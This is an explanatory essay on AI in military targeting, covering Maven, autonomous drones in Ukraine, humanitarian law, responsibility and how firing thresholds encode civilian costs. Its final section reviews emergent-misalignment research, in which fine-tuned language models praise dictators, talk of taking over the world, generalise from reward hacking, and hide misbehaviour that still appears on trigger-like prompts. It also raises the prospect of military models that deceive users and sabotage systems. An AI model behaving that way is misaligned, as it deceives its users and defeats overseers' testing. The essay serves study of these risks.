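# Whether AI Built for Lethal Efficiency Can Behave Ethically, and Who Is Responsible for What It Does

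## Weapons, targeting software and the two questions asked of them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence in attacks in two main ways. Some weapons carry software that selects a target after launch and strikes it without a person approving the choice. Other software, used at headquarters, sifts images and intercepted signals and proposes targets to the people who decide whether to attack. Engineers build both to help an army destroy targets quickly, so philosophers, lawyers and soldiers have asked whether such systems can behave ethically and who is responsible when they kill the wrong people. Each question has more than one meaning, and its answer depends on which is meant.

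### The stages of an attack

In outline, soldiers find a target, identify it, track it, decide whether to attack it, strike, and assess the result. Software now does part of the work at nearly every stage.

Finding means noticing that something is there. The US military's main tool for this is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. It draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Ukraine also uses Zvook stations, which cost about $500 each, to detect drones by their sound. They work at up to 4.8 kilometres and report detections to the army's shared battlefield map within 12 seconds. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, collected those figures in a March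 2025 report on the war, which is summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

The next task is to identify the object. Palantir trained Maven's image recognition on millions of labelled pictures, and the program draws yellow boxes round potential targets and blue outlines round friendly forces and no-strike zones. CSIS found that the range of automatic recognition on Ukrainian drones had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat. The labels, such as "tank", "artillery" or "infantry", record what an object looks like but not whether the law allows an attack on it.

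Tracking follows the target as it moves. The most widely used Ukrainian module at the time of the CSIS report, the VGI-9, could follow a vehicle at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

Someone then has to decide whether to attack, and with what. Maven proposes a munition and an aircraft or other platform for each target. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US agency that had been overseeing Maven, said in March 2026 that the system could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. One Army corps has reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

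Software often steers the drone in the last part of a strike. A Ukrainian pilot flies a small drone by video link and marks a target, then an onboard computer takes over. On a drone called the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, the computer steers for the final 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Jamming tends to cut the radio link before the drone arrives, so this guidance makes a large difference. CSIS put hit rates at 10 to 20 percent without it and 70 to 80 percent with it. The manufacturer claims a smaller improvement, of two to five times.

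Finally, someone checks what the weapon hit and whom it hurt, and decides whether to attack again. Flying a drone without a radio link defeats jamming of that link, but the drone then sends back no pictures, so its users have less evidence for this stage.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on such weapons use nearly the same wording, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* notes. The ICRC adds that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. An AI decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets or plans for people who decide whether to attack. Ukraine's last-500-metres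 guidance belongs to neither class, because a person has already picked the target and the software only delivers the weapon to it.

The border is less firm than the definitions suggest. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A reference entry titled *Warfare* (2026) applies the common scheme of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop to a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop because it both selects and engages targets, even though a commander can switch it off, but describes the difference as one of degree. It puts the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, in the same class. Autonomous weapons in this broad sense are decades old. The newer worry is about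 weapons that search for targets on the ground, where civilians live.

Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times that a Russian drone of that newer type reached the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Operators had launched about half a dozen small drones toward a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, chose the final aim point. On the way, one drone clipped the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three of them. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

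Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), however, treats the strike as a lesser form of autonomy, since people had chosen the petrol station and the software chose only where on it to aim. Whether humans or the software selected "the target" depends on whether that term means the station or the tank. The ICRC's wording favours the tank, because the operators did not know which object the drone would attack. The account of what the software did comes from Ukrainian investigators, who belong to one side of the war. But the onboard computer was unencrypted, so they could read its code, and Nvidia confirmed the make of the modules from photographs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

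Maven is the clearest current example of decision support. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the user base at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. Between those dates the United States went to war with Iran, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported "more than 20,000 active users" in March, so officials and journalists are probably not counting the same thing. Many users may never work with a target list, and "helped" does not specify how many of the 13,000 targets the software proposed. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems are also much discussed.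 Journalists have reported that they generate and rank targets for human approval, while the Israeli military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

There are no such numbers for autonomous weapons. Salon found no reliable count of AI-guided drones in Ukraine. It judged them a small share of the millions of drones that both sides have used, and a human chooses the target for most of them. Activists at the Geneva treaty talks of November 2026, which ended without binding rules, said that armies had used self-targeting drones in select cases but had not deployed them widely, according to an Associated Press report that WFTV carried.

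Even "select instances" is hard to make precise. CSIS reported in March 2025 that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield found, selected and attacked targets by itself. Yet Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reported that by May 2026 analysts were describing the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone that flies to a rough area over 100 miles away and finds military vehicles there. These accounts differ partly because the CSIS report is more than a year older than the accounts of the Hornet; loose definitions and wartime secrecy probably explain the rest. A fair summary for late 2026 is that decision support is routine in the US military, while weapons that choose their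 own ground targets are in combat use but still uncommon.

The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets. But in the targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026, it expects AI to start actions while humans monitor, and accepts that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by December Pentagon staff had deadlines for setting up the command.

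### Three rules for any attack

International humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war, applies to an attack no matter what software the attacker uses. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

*Distinction* allows attacks only on combatants and military objects, so a crew may fire on a column of tanks but not on a bus full of refugees.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. For example, a parked army truck is a lawful target, but a commander may not bomb it if they expect the bomb to kill forty people in the market beside it.

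The rule of *precautions* requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target and spare civilians. For example, a commander with a drone overhead should look again before bombing a building, and should wait until nightfall if the workers next door will have gone home by then.

Each rule requires something different of a machine. Distinction is only partly a matter of recognition, the task image software does best. A petrol station may serve commuters or fuel an army's trucks, and its propane tanks look the same in both cases. Proportionality requires comparing two quantities that have no common unit, and it concerns what the attacker expected, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach. Precautions are steps people take before and during an attack, including choosing a weapon they can still call back.

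### Two senses of "behave ethically"

The claim that a weapon can behave ethically can mean that its conduct meets moral and legal standards, so that it attacks only permitted targets, whatever the internal cause. It can also mean that the weapon acts for moral reasons, for example by holding fire because people in a building would die and their deaths count against firing.

People can also do the right thing for different reasons. One soldier spares a prisoner because he fears a court martial, another because he sees that killing the man would be wrong. An observer who saw only their conduct could not tell them apart. A drone that holds fire over a hospital because a classifier detected a red cross on the roof may have an excellent record of conduct, but that leaves almost entirely open whether it can act for moral reasons.

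Arguments in this field often switch from one sense to the other. Gordon Johnson of the US military's Joint Forces Command said in 2005 that robots do not get hungry or afraid or forget their orders, and would do a better job than humans. This is a claim about conduct, which tests and battlefield records could in principle confirm or refute. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* objects that claims of this type mistake consistency for morality, since machines do not seek revenge but cannot recognise mercy either. If the objection is about moral reasons, it does not refute Johnson's claim, because a machine with no grasp of mercy might still kill fewer civilians than frightened nineteen-year-old soldiers do.

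Filler's second point does bear on conduct. An algorithm trained in cities may reliably flag certain behaviour as hostile, but in the countryside the same behaviour may be ordinary farm life. The system then meets its specification and still picks out the wrong people. Meeting a specification is therefore weaker than meeting a moral or legal standard, even leaving aside the question of reasons.

The philosopher Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related distinction between AI systems as objects, tools that people make and use, and AI systems as subjects, to which ethics itself might apply. One can demand good conduct of a tool, but a system that acted for moral reasons would be a moral agent, which can deserve blame for failing to act for such reasons. *Warfare* takes the view that no existing weapon is a moral agent and that today's systems are tools used by operators.

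### Four senses of "responsible"

The second question is just as ambiguous. Calling someone responsible for a death can mean that they caused it, deserve blame for it, owe others an explanation, or are legally liable, so that a court or another authority can punish them or make them pay compensation.

Military practice already separates causing a harm from answering for it. Filler gives the case of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew's negligence leads to a collision. She did not steer the ship and may have made no mistake that night, but the Navy relieves her of command because a commander must answer for what happens under her command. Filler also warns against confusing this duty with traceability, the ability to reconstruct from logs how a system reached an output. Logs can help establish what caused a death, but not who must answer for it.

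A hypothetical strike shows how far the four can spread. An army's targeting software lists a warehouse as an ammunition depot. Sergeant Adler, whose job is to check the entry, has seen new footage of families queuing there for flour, but she marks the entry "verified" because she wants to end her shift. Lieutenant Brandt follows every procedure, has no reason to doubt the mark, and fires, killing eleven people. Colonel Castell commands the unit and had set up a sound process for checking entries.

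Brandt caused the deaths most directly, though Adler's false entry and the software's listing were also causes. Adler deserves the blame, and Castell owes the inquiry and the families an explanation. The state has to pay compensation, and Adler may also face a court martial, since the law can hold several parties responsible at once. The software was only a cause. The two questions are connected here because the software could deserve blame only if it were a moral agent, so anyone who wants to blame it must first show that it can act for moral reasons.

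If Adler had not lied and the listing had come from an error that nobody could have foreseen, Brandt would still have fired, Castell would still have to explain, and the state might still have to pay, but it would not be obvious who was to blame. Some philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no one can justly be held responsible.

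## How the goal given to a targeting system fixes what it will do

Targeting software scores each possible target and acts when the score reaches a cut-off. To build it, people start with a commander's aim, pick something measurable to stand in for it, collect labelled examples, train a program on them, and set the cut-off. Different people usually make these choices, and something the commander cared about can be lost at each step.

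### From an aim to a measure

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander wants to stop mortar fire on a town. Her staff cannot program that goal into a computer directly, so they choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. They use the number of mortar crewmen hit each week, which becomes the system's objective once engineers design the system to maximize it. The commander could stop the shelling by cutting off the crews' ammunition or arranging a local truce, but neither would add to the count. A rising count would look like success even if the enemy replaced every crew and the shelling continued.

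The US Army had to choose a goal for the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that General Michael Kurilla judged the officers developing it by "the efficiency of targeting" and not by software milestones, which left them free to change direction. That was a sensible way to run a software project, but efficiency relates output to time and staff, so the effect of the goal depends heavily on what counts as output. Army leaders defined output with some care, as 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, so a correct refusal to attack counts as much as a strike.

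Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, a critical opinion essay, says the goal has become hitting 1,000 targets an hour. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the only gains it gives figures for are speed, targets struck and staff saved. An army can count those the same day, but someone has to investigate each strike to find out how many of the targets were the right ones.

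### Labels and training

Engineers next need examples to train on. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 history of the project. In the mortar case, an analyst looks at a still from a drone and labels a man carrying a long tube "combatant" or "civilian". The picture does not show whether he belongs to a mortar crew or is mending an irrigation pipe, so the analyst goes by appearance. The trained program will estimate the chance that an analyst would have called a man a combatant, which equals the chance that he is one only if the analysts' labels were right.

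The labels can also be consistently biased. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, trace bias in military AI to society, data processing and algorithm development, and the way systems are used. Analysts might suspect young men of one ethnic group more readily than others. The archive might hold thousands of pictures of fighters and very few of farmers, or soldiers might use a program in the countryside that was trained on city data, as in Filler's example. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, warn that such bias may affect compliance with the rules on distinction, proportionality and, above all, precautions.

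During training, the program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The engineers choose how to measure the match. Standard methods aim for accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, as the computer scientist Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out. Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, so a missed gunner and a farmer marked as a gunner each count as one error. (With language models, training on a narrow task can also change conduct that the objective never mentioned, as the next section describes.)

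The best-known figures for Maven have the same weakness. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that the software correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. The software has probably improved since then. But even when the figures were new, nobody could tell from them how often it had missed a real target and how often it had mistaken a civilian lorry for a military one, which is the only one of the two errors that endangers the lorry's driver.

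### The firing threshold

The trained program estimates the probability, *p*, that each person in view is a combatant. Someone must then set the value of *p* above which the weapon fires or, in a decision-support system, the person appears on a list.

Let *V* be the value that the designers set on hitting a combatant and *C* the cost they set on killing a civilian, in the same units. Holding fire counts as zero. An attack gains *V* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth more than holding fire when

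*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0

Moving the terms in *C* to the right-hand side gives *p*(*V* + *C*) > *C*, and so the system engages when

*p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*)

This is a simple case of Elkan's general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. That rule can favor acting as though the less likely possibility were true. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud of that size would cost so much. Similarly, a weapon with a high *C* holds fire on a man who is probably a combatant, while one with a *C* below *V* can fire at a man who is probably a civilian.

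| Cost set on killing a civilian | Threshold | What the system does if its estimates are right |
|---|---|---|
| *C* = 0 | 0 | Fires at anyone who has any chance of being a combatant |
| *C* = *V* | 0.5 | Fires at anyone more likely than not to be a combatant |
| *C* = 9*V* | 0.9 | Fires only if the chance of hitting a civilian is below one in ten |
| *C* = 19*V* | 0.95 | Fires only if that chance is below one in twenty |

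*C* can be zero without anyone deciding that civilians do not matter. If engineers score a system only on the combatants it hits, they leave *C* out of the objective, and harm to civilians has weight zero in the calculation, however much everyone on the project cares about it. Damage to a water main or a hospital generator beside the target also has weight zero if the objective omits it. Elkan calls a set of costs unreasonable if a wrong answer is penalized no more than the right one. If a false alarm is penalized no more than a correct "no", the best policy under those costs is to answer "yes" every time, which here means to fire every time.

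A designer can also set *C* without noticing. In scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, the default threshold for sorting things into two classes is 0.5, and the library's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this is most likely not the best value for the task. Developers who kept such a default in a weapon would have treated killing one civilian as being as bad as hitting one combatant is good, perhaps without discussing it.

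Only the ratio of *C* to *V* affects the threshold, so a defence ministry that doubled both the penalty for civilian deaths and the value of a hit would not change the weapon's behaviour. Designers may also have good reasons to raise the value of a hit. A mortar crewman who escapes may kill people tomorrow, so the designers might add a penalty *M* for letting a combatant go, which changes the threshold to *C*/(*V* + *M* + *C*). With *C* at 9*V* and *M* at 2*V*, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.75. Two designers who care equally about civilians can therefore choose different thresholds because they disagree about how dangerous the enemy is.

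These values also depend on circumstances. Manson's sources, as described in Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), contrasted a battle at sea, where a miss hits water, with one in a city, where it hits civilians. They also expected the United States to accept more risk in wartime. The rule of proportionality does not specify a ratio of *C* to *V*, so whoever sets the threshold must choose one. Designers can also forbid firing in certain conditions regardless of the score (see the section on programming the laws of war).

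### How the number of combatants changes the result

The threshold rule needs the right *p*, which depends on how many combatants are in the population as well as how accurate the software is. In another invented example, an army scans a district of one million people with a program that detects 90 percent of combatants and wrongly flags 1 percent of civilians.

Suppose 20,000 of the people are combatants. The program flags 18,000 of them, along with 9,800 of the 980,000 civilians. Civilians then make up about 35 percent of the 27,800 people on the list.

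The army then moves the program, unchanged, to a quieter district of the same size with only 2,000 combatants. The program flags 1,800 of them and 9,980 of the 998,000 civilians, so about 85 percent of the list is civilians. An army that attacked everyone on this second list would be acting as if the harm of killing a civilian were less than a fifth of the benefit of hitting a combatant.

Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem. The program answers correctly for 98.8 percent of people in the first district and 99.0 percent in the second, so its accuracy rises slightly even though its list is much worse. A program that flagged nobody would be correct for 99.8 percent of people in the second district.

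Elkan gives a correction for this. Suppose that engineers trained the program on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, and it gives one man a score of 0.9, or odds of nine to one that he is a combatant. In the first district there are 49 civilians for every combatant. The corrected odds are nine to 49, so the probability that he is a combatant is about 0.16, which is too low to fire even if *C* were equal to *V*. The correction assumes that combatants look the same in the district as in the training data, and that civilians do too. It also requires a rough count of the combatants in the district, which an army may not have.

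A second check can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. If the army ran everyone on the second district's list through another test with the same error rates, 1,620 combatants and about 100 civilians would remain, making the list about 6 percent civilian. But two checks that rely on the same phone records or drone footage will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second will remove far fewer civilians. The same arithmetic applies to any software that picks individuals out of a population, as Israel's Lavender reportedly does.

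### When the proxy fails or conditions change

A proxy fails when it stops matching the thing it stands for while the system keeps working as designed. Hendrix's interview with Manson includes a case from Afghanistan in 2001. American troops were calling in a strike with a device that held the enemy's coordinates. Its battery ran out, and when the device came back on, it had reset the coordinates to its own position. The weapon struck the troops who had called for it. The coordinates were a proxy for the enemy, and once they were wrong, a more accurate weapon would only have hit the troops more reliably.

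Designers can build the same weakness into a weapon from the start. According to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, anti-radiation missiles, which armies use against radar stations and jammers, generally home in on the strongest radio source in their search area and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. Signal strength is a good proxy for an enemy radar where every transmitter is military, but not near a civilian airport.

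Proxies can also mislead the people who assess software. In a US Air Force exercise in 2025, staff officers took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the AI was 400 times faster per plan, but that not all of its plans would work. A count of plans includes the useless ones, which someone still has to find. Even if engineers never told the tools to produce as many plans as possible, a buyer who compares products by plans per minute will favor the tools that produce the most.

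In other cases the proxy was adequate in the conditions the system was trained in, but the conditions then changed. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program did well with data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence scores implied 90 percent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson blamed the training data.

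The gap between 25 and 90 percent matters more here than the low accuracy. If a program that recognised people overestimated its accuracy by the same amount, a designer who set *C* at 9*V* would get a weapon that fired when the true probability was 0.25, as if *C* were at most a third of *V*. The threshold protects civilians only to the extent that the estimate of *p* is accurate, and the program does not indicate when the estimate is wrong.

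That was a laboratory failure, but Maven has had similar trouble in the field. Its algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Its accuracy was below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Opponents also deliberately hide targets. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told the same outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

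People can correct for some of this if they notice it. Probasco describes soldiers who saw an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it, and operators who switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. Both responses require someone to watch the output and have time to act, which nobody can do for a drone that flies without a radio link.

### Whether weapons carry their makers' purposes

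Philosophers of technology disagree about how much of a bad result to attribute to the tool. The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a design can settle a social question in favour of one group. His best-known example was a set of low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He said the planner Robert Moses wanted them low to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers. Later scholars disputed the history, but the argument does not depend on it, since a bridge too low for buses keeps out bus passengers whatever the drivers intend.

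The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues more broadly that technologies shape what their users notice and which choices they believe they have. In his example, an ultrasound scan presents a foetus as a possible patient, so parents face decisions they would not otherwise have faced. By the same reasoning, Maven's yellow boxes present a landscape as a collection of possible targets.

The opposing view is that tools are neutral. A knife can cut bread or a throat, and only the person holding it does right or wrong. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* comes close to this view. It argues that an anti-radiation missile that hits a civilian transmitter has done what anyone should have predicted, so the fault lies with the people who fired it where it should not have been used. More generally, it argues that a weapon is reliable or unreliable only for a given task, place and user.

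Each view seems right about a different part of the system. A program that only estimates whether an object is a tank is fairly close to neutral, since soldiers could use it to attack tanks and a relief agency could use it to route a convoy around them. Adding a threshold and a weapon builds in a decision about how to weigh possible errors, and a user who has never seen the setting applies that decision with every shot. The neutral-tool view is therefore wrong about complete weapons, but it is right that the user also makes a choice. Where a commander sends the missile matters as much as how its designers built it, so the designers and the commander can both be at fault.

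A targeting system acts on the purposes in its design, which can differ from its makers' motives. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, gave some suppliers a book about the rescue of Yazidi women from the Islamic State group. The early team also reportedly offered a job to an applicant who wanted "to reduce the non-American population". If a humanitarian and that applicant each wrote software with the same labels and the same threshold, the two programs would treat civilians identically.

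### Schwarz's objection to optimisation

The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks that putting a value such as *C* into the objective corrupts ethical thinking, however high the value. She begins *On the new demise of ethics* by comparing the way armies calculate "collateral damage" to the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which someone must decide whether a runaway trolley kills one person or five. She argues that both turn people into quantities. The potential victim becomes a set of data points, and the soldier becomes someone who administers a calculation.

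People then attend only to questions that fit the calculation, and stop treating others, such as whether the two sides will be able to live in peace afterwards, as part of ethics. Schwarz also argues that moral deliberation takes time, and systems built for speed remove that time. Once restraint has become a variable, people with power can adjust it to suit their interests.

An objective can include civilian harm as well as enemy losses, so an optimising system need not disregard civilians. A designer who set *C* at 999*V*, for example, would get a threshold of 0.999. Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary and can include the severity of an illness, so a designer could add terms for damaged hospitals or water supplies. Writing the number down also has some value, because a lawyer can ask who chose 0.9 and why, but cannot inspect a standard that an officer applies without stating it.

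The reply is weaker against Schwarz's point about power. Changing *C* from 19*V* to *V* lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.5, and the soldiers using the system might never know. A change to a shared setting applies to every unit at once, whereas human commanders relax their standards unevenly in wartime, and some refuse to.

A threshold for each target does not limit the number of attacks. Schwarz said in Computer Weekly's *AI interview* that a weapon that is easy to use will probably be used more, and that more than a decade of drone warfare had not clearly reduced civilian casualties. Kraus also worries about the number of attacks, but he thinks the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear because software can also spot civilians whom people miss. He cites a Maven team member who claimed that earlier use of AI would have saved the ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul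 during the 2021 withdrawal. Nobody can test that claim, though it is not absurd.

Both could be right. If an army makes 100 attacks, each on one person, and 10 percent of them kill a civilian, ten civilians die. If new software then cuts the error rate to 5 percent but lets the army make 1,000 attacks, each attack is half as likely to kill a civilian, but 50 civilians die. To keep the deaths at ten, the army would need an error rate of 1 percent. A threshold of 0.99 would achieve that if the estimates were right, but someone would have to set *C* at 99*V* and keep it there.

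## What narrow training does to the wider conduct of language models

Unlike an image-recognition program, which does one job, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does many. Its makers first train it to predict text from a vast collection of writing, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A buyer can then *fine-tune* the model for a special purpose by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. An army that fine-tunes a model to plan attacks therefore has reason to ask whether this will change how the model behaves in other tasks.

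Armies are already buying such models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American projects including Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama that Scale AI fine-tuned for military planning, and Thunderforge, a pilot in which language models draft operations plans for regional commands.

### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The requests did not ask for flaws, and the replies did not disclose them.

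Betley's team then asked the model about topics unrelated to programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes. It also talked about killing humans and taking over the world, although its training examples contained nothing of the kind. The team called this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour after training on one narrow kind of bad conduct.

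Most answers were still harmless. The often-quoted 20 percent rate of harmful answers comes from eight questions that the team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, since choosing questions for their striking answers inflates the rate.

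Two control experiments help to identify the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so training on code was not enough to produce it. When the team used the same flawed code but changed the requests to say that it was for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

The code was nearly identical in both cases, so the model must have learned something besides how to write it. A programmer who writes flawed code for a teacher is being helpful, while one who slips the same flaws into a customer's software is being deceptive. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to imitate the second programmer in general, even when no one had mentioned code.

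### How widespread the effect is

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o also became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in a range of fields, but not after training on good advice in the same fields. When the researchers mixed the two, the result depended on the share of bad advice.

The effect is less consistent across models. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models whose internal settings are public. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete and had another AI model score the completions. Because any fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safety training, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. One sentence was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese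 model, wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code copy wrote that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun".

GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the other 12 models showed it in both training runs. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Three smaller or less finished models showed it in only one run. On this evidence, larger models are more susceptible.

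*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, found that all four models it tested became misaligned when fine-tuned on any of three datasets, which contained bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Some of the models had received extra early training on text about well-behaved AI, which improved their ordinary conduct but gave no real protection against the later fine-tuning.

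The choice of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues on a mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, which gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code but gave them about 42 percent of the time after training on bad medical advice. Insecure code may be a weak trigger for misalignment. If so, a model that gives no misaligned answers after training on insecure code could still give them after training on material more closely related to harming people, and military material is more closely related to that than code is.

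Training can have this effect even when it contains nothing harmful. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that training models on harmless examples of reward hacking could also cause emergent misalignment, though the effect was weak or absent in two Qwen models. A model that learns to cheat on one task because its objective is easily gamed may therefore also behave worse elsewhere.

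### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of characters from the text it first trained on, including doctors, honest officials, swindlers and tyrants. Later training makes it imitate a helpful assistant most of the time. Examples of covertly flawed code fit a bad character better than a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning on them shifts the model toward bad characters, which affects its answers on every subject.

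*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern in the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Four unrelated kinds of bad training had this pattern in common, and it existed in the model before any fine-tuning. Suppressing it throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. These results are much better evidence that the pattern causes broad misalignment than a correlation would be.

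A finding by Soligo and colleagues helps explain why training a model to write bad code also changes its other behaviour. The general change is easier for a model to learn than the narrow one, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). It also fits the training examples more closely and is more stable, according to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). A rule such as "behave badly" is simpler than "behave badly in code, when nobody has mentioned a security course, and well everywhere else".

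*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is best. It also notes that the bad behaviour varies with the training. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. That difference might be expected if both kinds of training have a common effect and each adds its own, but not if training simply switches a model from good to evil.

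### Preventing the effect, or hiding it

Schreiber and Goldstein think that developers can usually avoid the problem. They saved copies of each model every few steps during training and found that, on average, it had learned 93 percent of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment after insecure-code training.

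These remedies look easy to apply, but they may not remove the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers mixed good examples in with the bad ones, or added harmless training afterwards. The models then passed general tests, but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training material. Early stopping has a similar weakness in at least one case. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, their early-stopped copy of the large Qwen model did about as badly as the fully trained one.

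This is a particular problem for military buyers because a model fine-tuned on strike plans might answer every ordinary test question well and go wrong only when it receives something that looks like a strike plan, which is the kind of input the army bought it to handle. Testing would have to include inputs similar to those the model would receive in use.

### Models fine-tuned for military work

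No public study appears to have tested for emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned for military work. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry trying to make a model refuse less could end up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They did not test this conjecture, which is based on the civilian experiments.

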